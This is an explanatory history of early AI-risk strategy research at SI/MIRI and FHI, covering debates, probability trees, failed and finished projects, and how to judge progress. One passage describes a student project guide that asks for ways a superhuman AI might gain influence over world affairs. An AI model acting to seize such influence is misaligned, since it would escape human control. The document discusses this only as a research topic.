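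Readers offered several safeguards:

- A separate team could judge whether the project was feasible, so that the people who would build the AI were not judging their own work.
- Testers could work in mild opposition to the builders, as they did in a team that wrote software for NASA.
- Two groups could examine the same design, one trying to show that it was feasible and the other that it wasn't.
- Dozens of teams could submit designs and attack each other's, which is how cryptographers choose standard algorithms.

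Some of these safeguards rely on the teams making different mistakes, and one reader cited research suggesting that separate teams writing the same software make some of the same mistakes. The larger problem was that, by Dai's calculation, the safeguards would double the necessary resources or multiply them several times, and would slow the work down. A careless team could get funding earlier and would probably finish first.

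Muehlhauser joined the thread in 2013 and said he had nothing special to add about sanity. MIRI was still years from recruiting such a team, so he asked whether the question mattered yet. Dai thought it did. He argued that if safety made Friendly AI this difficult to build, working on it now was less likely to help, while the harm from speeding up AI in general stayed the same. People drawn in by the mathematics might also go on to work on problems that were useful to anyone building an AI. Dai saw no obvious downside of this kind to getting more people interested in strategy, and he couldn't understand why MIRI was making "almost no efforts" to do it.

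That was unfair, as Dai partly conceded when Muehlhauser reminded him of the strategy posts and interviews on MIRI's own blog. Muehlhauser's main defence was that technical work would itself answer strategic questions, such as how hard Friendly AI is, what kind of researcher it needs, and which parts are too dangerous to publish. He compared it to starting a business, where at some point building the product teaches more than further analysis. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far", though they had not been running for long.

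Muehlhauser asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort in it to one with 40. Dai wasn't sure, because an almost-Friendly AI might have goals close enough to human values to involve people, but wrong in a way that makes them suffer. That would be worse than an AI indifferent to them. Muehlhauser agreed that this could happen. The next month he discussed MIRI's plans with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (a graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist). He said that nobody would find out how large the danger was through philosophy alone, and that they would have to try to build the systems. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), also records a second reason for doing technical work, which was that it attracted cleverer people. Muehlhauser was getting some of them to read Bostrom's draft and think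 about strategy. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

The difficulty of finding strategists explains the low output well. MIRI responded by recruiting mathematicians, which prolonged the problem because they mostly produced mathematics. But the shortage of strategists doesn't explain why qualified people disagreed. When Dai asked Muehlhauser in 2013 where their main disagreement lay, Muehlhauser skimmed 18 of Dai's posts and still had to guess.

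### A tree of made-up numbers

In 2012 Dai also asked how SI and FHI planned to get from many separate considerations to a recommendation. He knew of no way except intuition to weigh the known arguments against each other, for example to compare the risk that ideas leak from a Friendly AI team with the decades that embryo selection would take.

Muehlhauser had tried to build such a scale that spring. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, he described using a probability tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. The probabilities of the branches at each fork add up to 1. His first fork was over which big event would happen first. For illustration, he gave unfriendly AI a probability of 0.52, "Doom" (some other catastrophe) 0.35, whole brain emulation 0.07, Friendly AI 0.01 and anything else 0.05. Each of these could branch again, and the analyst assigns a value to the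 outcome at the end of each path.

The analyst can then evaluate an action $a$ with the expected utility rule, where the value of each event $e$ at the first fork is the chance that things go well afterwards:

$$P(\text{good} \mid a) = \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,P(\text{good} \mid e, a)$$

Muehlhauser's example of an action was a "private push", in which somebody outside government who cares about safety invests at least $30 billion in brain emulation within 30 years. He did not work the example through, so the probabilities here are invented. Suppose Friendly AI has a 0.01 chance of coming first and emulation has a 0.07 chance. Suppose also that the outcome is good if Friendly AI comes first, good half the time if emulation does, and bad otherwise. Without the push, the chance of a good outcome is $0.01 + 0.07 \times 0.5 = 0.045$. If the push raises emulation's chance to 0.12 by reducing unfriendly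 AI's, the chance of a good outcome rises to 0.07 and the money is well spent. But the research might instead help somebody build a brain-like AI. If that lowers emulation's chance to 0.05, the chance of a good outcome falls to 0.035, which is worse than without the push.

In principle, people can compare leaks, delays and brain scanners on a common scale, by how much each changes the chance of a good outcome. Muehlhauser imagined a tree with hundreds or thousands of forks, and software to show which inputs affected the result most. But he said the project was much too large for him to take on at the time, and he worried that a tree full of "made-up probabilities" might not help much.

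His readers had the same doubt. One complained that the post explained how to use a tree but not how to choose the numbers. Another thought the categories were too broad for anyone to estimate. He argued that an unfriendly AI that comes out of a failed attempt at Friendly AI differs from one that comes out of ordinary research, and that its probability depends on technical details nobody would know until somebody was building it.

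In *Strategic research on AI risk*, Muehlhauser pointed to an encouraging precedent. Norman Rasmussen analysed the safety of nuclear power plants before any of them had had an accident, and correctly predicted several details of the one at Three Mile Island. One commenter credited his use of Bayesian statistics. Another gave more of the credit to his fault trees, which divide a reactor into components and combine their separate chances of failure. The fault trees seem the better explanation, but the method was hard to copy because it depends on knowing how often each part fails. Valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, but nobody had comparable records for the parts of an intelligence explosion.

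Later trees had the same trouble. *AI Probability Trees* summarises one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps from the invention of sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 to an existential catastrophe. His probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could defend a guess about the year 2070 to within ten points, and Carlsmith himself no longer fully endorses his numbers. How the numbers are combined also matters. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

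The lack of a way to weigh considerations explains some of the low output, because writers without one can't finish an argument for a single strategy. It explains less of the disagreement. Laying out an argument as a tree helps people find the step they disagree about, which Dai and Muehlhauser badly needed, but it doesn't give them a way to settle the disagreement.

### Different intuitions and no feedback

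Muehlhauser said that SI and FHI were still in the qualitative stage that normally comes before quantitative analysis. Dai replied that many considerations would each need a new method, and that it might not be possible to analyze a large share of them until the Singularity happened. As an example, he asked how confident a small team working on Friendly AI in secret, with limited time, could reasonably be that its design was correct. He said there must be some upper limit and that a strategist needs to know roughly where it is, but he had no idea how to derive it, other than to make it up. He thought this problem alone could easily take a team several years.

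In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai approached the question indirectly by taking an outside view, which means judging a project by how similar ones have turned out. Past attempts at philosophical problems suggest that a team is very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to many of them at once. But this method requires deciding which past projects are similar and how far this team might be an exception, and Dai asked his readers for help with both. These two judgments still relied on intuition, though they were perhaps easier to discuss than the original question.

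Dai's uncertainty here was logical and philosophical, as it had been in 2011 when he wrote about the difficulty of Friendly AI. People with the same facts can disagree about such questions indefinitely, as the best-informed participants did, and hiring more people would only have added more intuitions. In 2013 Dai thought an intelligence explosion was about equally likely to be fast and local, as Yudkowsky expected, or slower and spread across the economy, as Hanson did. He thought the outcome would probably be terrible either way. Christiano seemed about as uncertain as Dai over which would happen but was much more optimistic about both, and Dai wasn't entirely sure why.

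Experts in other fields also start with different intuitions, but they later learn that some of them were wrong. Strategists did not get that feedback. When Dai suggested that strategy could attract a research community on LessWrong as decision theory had, Muehlhauser answered that people joined the work on decision theory because they could see results. With strategy, he said, "we may never know" which option would have been better, or at least not for another five years. Salamon disagreed, saying that people at FHI sometimes discussed odd ideas around a whiteboard and felt they were making progress when one sounded promising. That feeling may well keep researchers interested, but it doesn't show that their ideas are right.

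The community was to blame for some of the missing feedback. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that he could not properly rebut SI's case because it was too vague and didn't make clear which of several possible replies SI would defend. A clearer argument would at least have let critics find mistakes in the reasoning, although criticism can't supply facts about technologies that don't exist yet.

MIRI looked for such facts in 2013, through interviews and studies of how well people plan for future decades. In his review, Muehlhauser found no easy and strong tests of MIRI's assumptions, and most of what MIRI learned changed its opinions only slightly. He thought it might take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get one 2:1 update about something that mattered, meaning evidence twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. One such update would have moved Dai from 50% to 67% on whether an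 intelligence explosion will be fast. At that rate, he would have needed more than 40 theses, all supporting the same answer, to reach 95%.

Scarce feedback accounts for both problems. People kept their different intuitions because nothing forced them to give any up, and they wrote little because the work seemed to lead nowhere. If this explanation is right, a larger field would still be stuck as long as the evidence stayed weak, whereas if the problem was a shortage of staff, growth should have helped. The later history favours the feedback explanation. Convergence Analysis, which does strategy research full-time, writes in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions, and that people working on AI governance therefore still lack the clarity they need to choose between their options.

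## What happened when they tried to organise the work?

Between 2008 and 2018, people around SI and FHI started at least eight projects to turn the ideas about AI in their private notes and conversations into a form others could use. Some dealt with strategy directly, while others were meant to supply the explanations and forecasts that a strategist needs. About half finished something, usually on a smaller scale than their founders had hoped.

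### A model of the future and a series of posts

The earliest attempt was The Uncertain Future, a web application that SI's staff and visiting fellows built mostly in the summer of 2008 and released in December 2009. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) objected to futurists who describe a single course of events in detail. Such stories are easy to picture, and psychologists have found that even experts trust such scenarios too much.

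Visitors to the site answered separate questions, such as how long Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) would continue, how much computing power it takes to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war was. They answered each question by pointing and clicking to draw a probability distribution. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could defer to the experts' estimates shown next to the answer box.

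The program combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a diagram of how each variable changes the chances of the others over time. The programmers fixed the diagram and visitors supplied the numbers. Many visitors found that the future they considered most likely had a probability below 50%, because it depended on several uncertain answers all being right. If somebody is 80% sure of each of five independent answers, the chance that all five are right is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

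The builders also hoped to help people who disagreed, by letting two visitors compare their answers and find the one that explained why. Dai and Muehlhauser were still trying to do this by hand in 2013. The model only estimated when advanced AI might arrive, and didn't cover what anybody should do about it. Rayhawk and colleagues called it an early trial, and wanted to follow it with a platform where many people could add parts, including decisions, to a shared model. They evidently hadn't built this by July 2012, because Salamon was then working on a new, simple model of AI risk in MATLAB or a similar program (Muehlhauser, *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, 2012).

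Muehlhauser made his own attempt in prose that year, planning *AI Risk and Opportunity* as a strategic analysis in instalments. He began with the history of the subject, from Samuel Butler's worries about machines in 1863. A timeline of early ideas followed on 31 March 2012, a list of open questions on 1 April, and then the probability tree with its invented numbers. One reader objected that knowing who first had an idea does little to help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that his research and editing assistants had done most of the work on the history. He also thought the history would reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusions about AI independently.

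The reader had a point, because the series got no further than a sketch of how to compare plans. In July Muehlhauser wrote that he would have liked the money to hire a researcher to continue it. But pedrochaves, a contributor to the LessWrong wiki, made use of the history by turning it into a reference article, *History of AI Risk Thought*.

### Papers by competition

When Muehlhauser arrived at SI he found enough material for 30 to 60 academic papers lying around in blog posts, mailing lists and people's heads. A good paper could take 150 to 800 hours of staff time. At that rate, one person working full-time would have needed between two and 24 years to clear the backlog. With Louie Helm, a colleague at SI, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, he worked out a way to hand most of the labour to other people, and described it in *Is community-collaborative article production possible?* (2012):

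1. A staff member chooses a topic and writes an abstract, with notes on what the paper should contain.
2. A paid remote researcher finds and summarises the literature.
3. LessWrong readers have a month to write the paper. The authors of the best entries get comments and another three weeks to revise.
4. The winner gets $1,200, the runner-up $500 and the third-placed author $200.
5. An experienced writer improves the winning entry and borrows the best parts of the others.
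6. A staff member and an editor polish the result and send it to a journal. The staff member, the winner and the researcher share the credit.

They hoped this would bring the staff time down to between 50 and 150 hours a paper.

The post mentioned the Polymath Project as a rough parallel. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had started that project on his blog in January 2009 by asking "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?", and the post's title echoed his question. Gowers invited anyone to help find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, any fixed share of the squares must contain a complete line. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

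Muehlhauser's plan was less like Gowers's Polymath project than it seems. Polymath contributors worked on one problem together, and any of them could check whether a proposed step was valid. SI's entrants would have written rival drafts alone, and only the staff could have told them whether a draft captured what Yudkowsky or Shulman meant. Later Polymath projects had mixed results even with the advantages of mathematics.

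Several readers disliked asking an unknown number of people to work when most of them would earn nothing. An entrant in an earlier health contest defended the practice. For 20 to 30 hours of work, the entrant had expected a 10% chance of $5,000, a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 50% chance of $500, which is worth $850 on average. The entrant actually won $500, or about $20 an hour, which was still better than fast-food work. But SI's new prizes totalled only $1,900, so each of ten equally good entrants could expect an average of $190 for something close to a conference paper.

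SI had also tested its readers' patience. Of 41 people who had asked it about remote research work, 16 had sent in trial work and two had got some kind of job. One of the others, an unemployed student who had heard nothing for almost a month, was reluctant to spend another 20 to 40 hours on a contest.

The first step had a deeper problem, because some of the ideas existed only in a few busy people's heads. A contributor who had tried to turn some decision theory results into an article found the work "pointless and unpleasant", partly because it was hard to guess which parts would confuse readers. Muehlhauser offered to add the explanations himself, but said they would first need to talk enough for him to understand the results. The plan would have saved time on searching and polishing, but it would have done much less to get these unwritten ideas onto the page.

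One reader suggested running a pilot first, and the reply was "That's the plan." Someone later asked how it had gone, but nobody answered. Muehlhauser's review that July lists nearly a dozen new remote researchers and more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, but no paper contest, so the pilot probably never ran. SI increased its output without it, and paying writers directly seems to have helped.

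### A large wiki and a small one

In May 2012, Muehlhauser's *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* proposed a larger project, an online encyclopaedia of about 110 articles for educated readers, on subjects from AI arms races to whole brain emulation. SI would choose the authors, and experts' comments would replace formal peer review.

Muehlhauser mainly argued that a journal article takes all its readers through the same material in the same order, although they get stuck in different places. On a wiki, someone who already believed that AI might come soon could go straight to the pages on why it would be hard to confine. He also described gifted mathematicians who told SI that its published picture didn't make sense. The staff would agree, and explain that nobody had ever written up 4 of its 55 pieces.

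He estimated that the wiki would take two years and 1,920 hours of staff time, worth about $48,000. (The proposal says 80 hours a week, but a commenter noticed that 1,920 hours only fits 80 hours a month.) Remote researchers and writers would cost $384,000 and the site itself $30,000, for a total of $462,000, or about $4,200 an article. In each of the two years, the wiki would have taken between a third and nearly half of SI's recent annual income.

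Dai voted for spending the money on other things. He wanted SI to write down its unpublished ideas as briefly as possible, improve LessWrong's existing wiki, and push for AI risk to become a proper academic subject. He had noticed that Muehlhauser's series tended to lay out the basics carefully, then end up "petering out before actually getting to the good stuff". He did not want SI to repeat this on a larger scale.

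Others doubted that anyone would keep the pages up to date. The person who ran FHI's private wiki said it hadn't been a great success, and that a neglected public one would be embarrassing. Muehlhauser replied that FHI had never put enough money into its wiki, whereas he intended to pay people. He had no hope of doing it with volunteers alone, since far fewer than 20% of the people who offered to help SI turned out to be useful.

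Dai's cheaper suggestion worked. By early November SI had created or greatly expanded many articles on LessWrong's existing wiki, and *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) thanks 11 people for them. The project's manager had put content ahead of presentation and asked the community to tidy up the grammar and style where they were still rough.

In the comments, one reader listed 12 more articles that someone should write or expand. Updates to the list show that volunteers wrote eight of them, and that one user, AlexMennen, wrote seven of those.

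Wikipedia works in a similar way. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut, 2008) found that adding editors improved an article only when they coordinated well, and otherwise made it worse. In large groups, it helped when a few editors did most of the work and so gave the article its structure. Discussing the plan did not have the same benefit. A manager with 11 contributors fits this pattern, and so does AlexMennen. The comparison is limited, because Wikipedia's editors summarise published work, and much of what SI wanted in its encyclopaedia had never been published.

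SI had described the small project as preparation for the large one, but the large one never followed. In April 2013 MIRI decided not to spend much time on explanatory writing that year, partly because a survey article and Bostrom's book were coming. Within a year Muehlhauser had partly changed his mind. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* he concluded that explaining finished research is usually worth more per hour than doing new strategic research, because MIRI and FHI had such a large backlog of finished work to explain. He still did not revive the wiki. Years later a commenter on the original proposal asked why nobody had built the wiki, and got no reply.

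Dai's warning was therefore right about the large wiki, but Muehlhauser's habits were only part of the reason. SI was also short of money. In July 2012 Muehlhauser complained that one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge, enough to cover nearly all the staff time the wiki would have needed.

### One author and a publisher

*Superintelligence* covers much of what Muehlhauser wanted in the encyclopaedia, including how fast an intelligence explosion might be, what goals an AI is likely to have, and whether an Oracle would be safer than an agent. Bostrom wrote it himself. He directed FHI, so he could make the book his main research for several years. His colleagues worked on the same questions, and MIRI's staff commented on his drafts.

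The book may have taken as much labour as the wiki would have. Muehlhauser said it took many person-years, and at the $25 an hour he assumed for SI's staff, the wiki's budget for staff and writers would have paid for between eight and nine person-years. But Bostrom did not have to recruit dozens of writers or reconcile their articles, and he could decide for himself what to leave out. Work on a book also ends when the author hands it to the publisher. One commenter on the wiki proposal had suggested that SI write a book instead and keep it up to date, because readers could work through it from the beginning.

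Other work could also build on the book once it was finished. MIRI planned a reading guide for it and put off publishing a set of research projects for students until the book came out, because the projects would then be much easier to describe.

Other groups could not easily copy this success. Muehlhauser had written in the wiki proposal that authors with Bostrom's skill and productivity are extremely rare, and that almost none of them care about AI risk. He had turned to crowds and contests partly because he couldn't hire a second Bostrom. So the book shows what one unusually able author can do with a salary and several years, but an ordinary author with the same support might have produced nothing.

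### Smaller questions

The student research projects were a way to divide strategy into pieces that one person could finish. Muehlhauser had noticed that many graduate students, but not professors, were asking MIRI what to work on. The students' advisers also told him that finding good projects took a lot of time. Beckstead had set a precedent by writing a useful dissertation on shaping the far future, partly as a result of conversations with FHI.

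Katja Grace, who had already written a report for MIRI on how fast algorithms improve, wrote *Project guide* with Muehlhauser. It asks a student to list concrete ways in which an AI that outperforms people at every job might gain influence over world affairs. The student should collect ideas from LessWrong, from fiction and from people who have thought about the question, then work out which are plausible. Before publishing, the student should check that none of the ideas is at once destructive, non-obvious and possible without a superintelligence. The guide names five journals that might accept the paper and recommends talking to Bostrom, but it offers no money, deadline or supervisor. It is not clear that anyone took the project up.

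AI Impacts, which Grace and Christiano started in 2014, worked on small questions itself instead of handing them to strangers. Many were factual, such as how quickly particular technologies had improved. The organisation now publishes its work as a wiki, which includes the page *Early Views of AI* and material on the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the arguments for AI risk, and open research problems. The wiki is probably the closest anyone has come to the encyclopaedia that Muehlhauser wanted, but it did not need 110 articles to be useful, because each answer was worth having on its own.

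When MIRI moved to mathematics in 2013, it also changed how it was organised. It had already handed over its courses in reasoning. It now passed its annual conference to another organisation and concentrated on research. It preferred short workshops to hiring because they were a quick and cheap way to learn which arrangements produced results.

The first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants. They found a partial way around Alfred Tarski's 1930s theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. They showed that a system that assigns probabilities to sentences can describe its own probabilities with an error as small as one likes. According to MIRI's review of 2013, that year produced about as much public research on Friendly AI as all earlier years combined.

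By the ordinary standards of a research group this was the most productive reorganisation of the period, though it suited mathematics better than strategy.

### Arbital

The most ambitious project was Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky designed. He first suggested it to the programmer Alexei Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev found that practically all earlier attempts to map human knowledge were defunct, and turned him down. After failing to think of a better start-up, Andreev returned to the idea and began building the site in January 2015.

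The team planned to build Arbital in five stages. It would begin with explanations, giving each reader a sequence of pages suited to what they already knew, then add debate, notifications, page ratings and finally user ratings. The team cared most about AI safety, but thought a site devoted to it and written mostly by Yudkowsky would carry little authority. So in 2016 the team, by then three people besides Yudkowsky, concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics.

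Everyone the team asked wanted to read such explanations, but hardly anyone was willing to write them. At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular writers and, as Andreev recalled, 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The team built a question-and-answer system that got almost no questions, and spent months adjusting the software that arranged the pages when there were only about 30 of them. Andreev had wanted to show people a simple version early, but Yudkowsky thought that users couldn't give useful opinions until they saw the finished product, and that he could find users once it was ready.

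In August 2016 they raised $300,000 from about nine investors. They then switched to a debate site where people could attach probabilities to claims and reuse the claims in other posts. Andreev burned out early in 2017. His two colleagues left, and he spent the rest of the year on a third version. In January 2018 he announced that he was closing the company and giving the software to MIRI. LessWrong includes his account of the failure in its *Postmortems & Retrospectives* collection.

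Andreev thought he should have looked for users much sooner and should never have built features he didn't understand. He also wrote that almost everyone in the community wanted better online debate but almost nobody would do any work for it, and he admitted that he was the same.

A mathematician who had agreed to think about writing for Arbital, but never did, offered a less gloomy explanation. They found it almost too easy to write answers on Math StackExchange, where somebody has asked a question and quickly says thank you. Arbital's full design included rewards for writers, but the team never built them. A founding member of Czech Wikipedia added that a dedicated group with its own ranks and rewards writes most of the encyclopaedia, contrary to the popular belief that passing strangers do. Arbital tried to create such a group and the software for it at the same time.

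### What the finished projects had in common

The table lists eight of these efforts. It leaves out MIRI's workshops, which were not about strategy.

| Project | Who was to do the work | Needed volunteers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Uncertain Future | SI staff and visiting fellows | No | Working demonstration |
| *AI Risk and Opportunity* | Muehlhauser and assistants | No | Stopped after a few instalments |
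| Paper contests | Contest entrants, then staff | Yes | Probably never ran |
| Scholarly wiki | Mostly paid remote writers | No | Never built |
| LessWrong wiki expansion | A manager and 11 contributors | Partly | Finished |
| *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | No | Published |
| Project guides | Graduate students | Yes | No clear sign of use |
| Arbital | A small team and outside writers | Yes | Closed after three years |

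All three projects that relied on outsiders coming forward failed or left little trace. Arbital is the most telling case, because it had money and full-time staff but still could not get enough people to write. The projects that finished started with people who were already available and a task they could complete in the time they had.

*AI Risk and Opportunity* had an author and assistants and needed no volunteers, but it still stopped. Muehlhauser was also running SI, and he said he lacked the money to hand the series to somebody else. The large wiki failed for lack of money before anyone could find out whether its design was sound. Having one author in charge isn't enough, and neither is a plan to pay people, because the work also has to be somebody's main job for long enough.

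Eight cases are too few to establish even that. Suppose a feature of a project is unrelated to success, and its presence is as random as a coin toss. The chance that it still matches the results of eight projects, in either direction and with at most one exception, is 18 in 256, or about 7%. Someone who considers 20 such features has about a 77% chance of finding at least one that seems to explain the record. There are easily 20 to consider, including the budget, the number of people, the software, the founder's other duties and the year.

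The cases are not independent either. Muehlhauser led or helped to design four of the eight, so if he started more than he could finish, as Dai suspected, his projects would make strategy look harder to organise than it is. Bostrom's book differs from the other cases in its author's talent as well as its organisation. The evidence from Wikipedia also favours a small core of people who do most of the work. It is stronger because it covers many articles, but they are encyclopaedia articles rather than work on strategy.

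Most of the projects that finished did not try to choose between plans. The Uncertain Future estimated dates, and the LessWrong wiki explained terms. It is fairly easy to tell when such work is complete, just as Gowers's contributors could stop once they had a proof. Nobody had said what a complete strategy should contain or how to tell a good one from a bad one, so when Muehlhauser's series stopped, neither he nor his readers could tell how much was left.

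## What would count as progress in strategy?

Dai suggested a test in the exchange that followed his 2012 question. He asked Muehlhauser how long SI and FHI would need, if they put everything else aside, to write a document that argued for one specific strategy and dealt with every important consideration already raised. If they could do it in a reasonable time, perhaps two years, Dai would concede that strategy work was not bogged down. Writings that only explained the considerations would hardly change his mind, unless he could see how they would add up to an overall argument.

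People in the field have judged progress by at least six other criteria, often without stating them: a clearer map of the questions, consensus, clarity about what to do, accurate predictions, effects on the world, and limits on the damage if a strategy turns out to be wrong. A group can do well on some of these and badly on others.

### A finished argument

Dai's test is easy to apply up to a point. A critic needs only a list of considerations to check whether the document answers each one. Dai's example of a consideration was the point about cryptographers' errors that Karnofsky had quoted.

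Muehlhauser first pointed to two works in progress. FHI planned to publish policy recommendations with Bostrom's book or soon after it, and SI was working on a scholarly wiki, which he thought it could finish within two years. He did not know what either would recommend, except that SI would probably propose research on Friendly AI. When Dai asked how anyone would get from the considerations to the recommendations, Muehlhauser replied that the recommendations would not be final. Many of them would both make progress in a direction that looked promising and provide information, for example about how hard Friendly AI is or whether a small non-profit team could build it.

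An invented example shows when this makes sense. Plan A is worth 100 if a small team can build a Friendly AI and nothing if it can't, and the chance that it can is 30%. Plan B is worth 40 either way, so B is the better choice for now. Suppose a pilot project would reveal for certain whether A can work. The group would then choose A in 30% of cases and B in the rest, for an expected value of

$$0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 40 = 58.$$

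The pilot is therefore worth up to 18, even though nobody knows yet which plan is right. A pilot that is right only 70% of the time is worth about 4. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after an encouraging result, A would have only a 39% chance of working and the group would still choose B. Gathering information is a good reason for a project only if some possible result would change the plan.

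Dai's test gives no credit for a useful pilot and can give too much to a document. A writer can address every consideration on the list and still weigh them badly, since nobody had a method for weighing them. The list also contains only what people have thought of so far. Yudkowsky's case for starting on Friendly AI early looked much stronger before Dai listed the ways the work might help a rival.

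### A better map of the questions

Dai saw little progress in explaining the considerations, but others thought this was the most urgent work, including Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) called it "disentanglement research", meaning research in an area where people have not yet properly defined the main concepts, questions and methods. He gave Bostrom as an example of someone good at it.

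Flynn argued that most policy work had to wait for this research. He did not know, for instance, whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether companies should be strictly liable for accidents. A wrong guess would be hard to undo, because people who have just lobbied for a law can't easily get the opposite one passed. He thought only three or four recommendations were already safe to make, including paying for safety research and avoiding arms races.

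Ben Garfinkel, who had helped Flynn develop the idea, described what a useful result might look like. Researchers could classify the ways AI might develop, from steady improvement to a sudden jump, clearly enough to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about such scenarios for years and still struggled to tell each other exactly what they meant.

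One way to judge a map is by whether it turns vague questions into ones that other researchers can answer, and whether they then answer them. Flynn thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise once somebody had done it, but he couldn't explain how to do it. He advised people to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

Recognising it may be harder than he thought, because a tidy classification can look right to people who don't know enough to fault it. One reader with experience of the medical establishment imagined ten clever outsiders sorting it into neat hypotheses, and expected a veteran could refute them in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies that are just as complicated, so this reader thought strategists might learn more by working inside them.

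Mapmaking can also become a reason to postpone decisions indefinitely. Another reader told Flynn that delay has drawbacks too, since less careful people will make recommendations in the meantime and gain influence by being early. Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed".

### Consensus and clarity

Consensus is easier to measure than the quality of a map. A researcher can ask informed people which intermediate goals they support and see how closely their answers agree. Intermediate goals are nearer-term aims, such as passing a law, that should improve the eventual outcome. By 2021, Muehlhauser, who oversaw grants for AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other experienced people and had found very little consensus.

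Muehlhauser also distinguished consensus from strategic clarity, which means knowing enough about which goals are worth pursuing to act on them. His foundation did not need experts to agree before it spent large sums on a goal, but it did need clarity. He thought the two usually went together, and that people in this field disagreed because the underlying questions were hard to settle with evidence. But either can exist without the other, since a funder may have good evidence for a goal that most colleagues reject, and a group may agree on a goal that nobody has examined.

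Clarity is hard to reach partly because of sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm overall. Muehlhauser explained this problem in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less hostile by increasing economic growth, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

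He gave an example with two grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. The second has the same 40% chance of doing good, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.2 \times (-100) + 0.4 \times 0 = 20$$

Each unit now costs $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to help as to harm. A funder who will pay at most $30,000 a unit should make the first grant and refuse the second. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the expected benefit is zero, and a more skilful team would not improve it, because harm would still be as likely as benefit.

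Dai and Karnofsky had both raised this difficulty about SI's work on Friendly AI before it had a name.

We could measure clarity by asking people to write down the chance that a goal would do harm, or by watching whether they would spend money on it. With either method, we can mistake confidence for knowledge. People can also easily achieve a kind of clarity by choosing goals too weak to hurt anyone. In reply to Muehlhauser, one reader proposed making sure that influential people are well equipped to make good decisions about AI, and expected few objections. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even on goals of this kind. Some critics thought they might do harm, while others only doubted they would matter much.

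### When agreement is a good sign

A reader of Flynn's post argued that if many people develop their own ways of thinking about AI and all conclude that the same action is desirable, their agreement is good evidence for the action. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are $(0.6/0.4)^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If four of them copied the fifth, the probability is still only 60%.

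Sensible people can end up copying each other without meaning to. The philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a game in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or blue. Each player sees only their own marbles but hears the earlier announcements. Suppose the first three players say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first player must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out or outweighs the fourth player's evidence, and the second announcement adds a little more weight to red. So the fourth player says red too, as does everyone after that. From the fourth player on, the announcements no longer reveal what people drew, and the group can agree on the wrong colour even when their marbles together pointed to the right one. Groups in laboratory versions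 of the game also waste much of their information.

People may also hide their disagreement. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses a model by Mohseni and Williams in which people feel pressure to say what their neighbours say. Their stated opinions are least informative when everybody is connected to one central person. Mohseni and Williams found that such groups still reach the truth in the long run, though this doesn't hold under some other assumptions. The early strategy community had a few central figures. The reader of Flynn's post who made the case for agreement also suggested that the prestige of people such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky made others less creative, and that Yudkowsky could be grumpy with those who disagreed.

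Zollman had earlier shown that even honest sharing of evidence can lead a group astray. His 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The new treatment is actually better, but the four give this probabilities of only 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so just the last two try it. Both are unlucky and get results that are more likely if the treatment is worse, by 0.6 to 0.4. When everyone hears about both results, the most optimistic researcher's odds become

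$$\frac{0.66}{0.34} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.86,$$

which is a probability of 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment. Nobody tests the new one again, so nobody discovers the mistake. Had the optimist known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test. This much bad luck has a 16% chance of happening.

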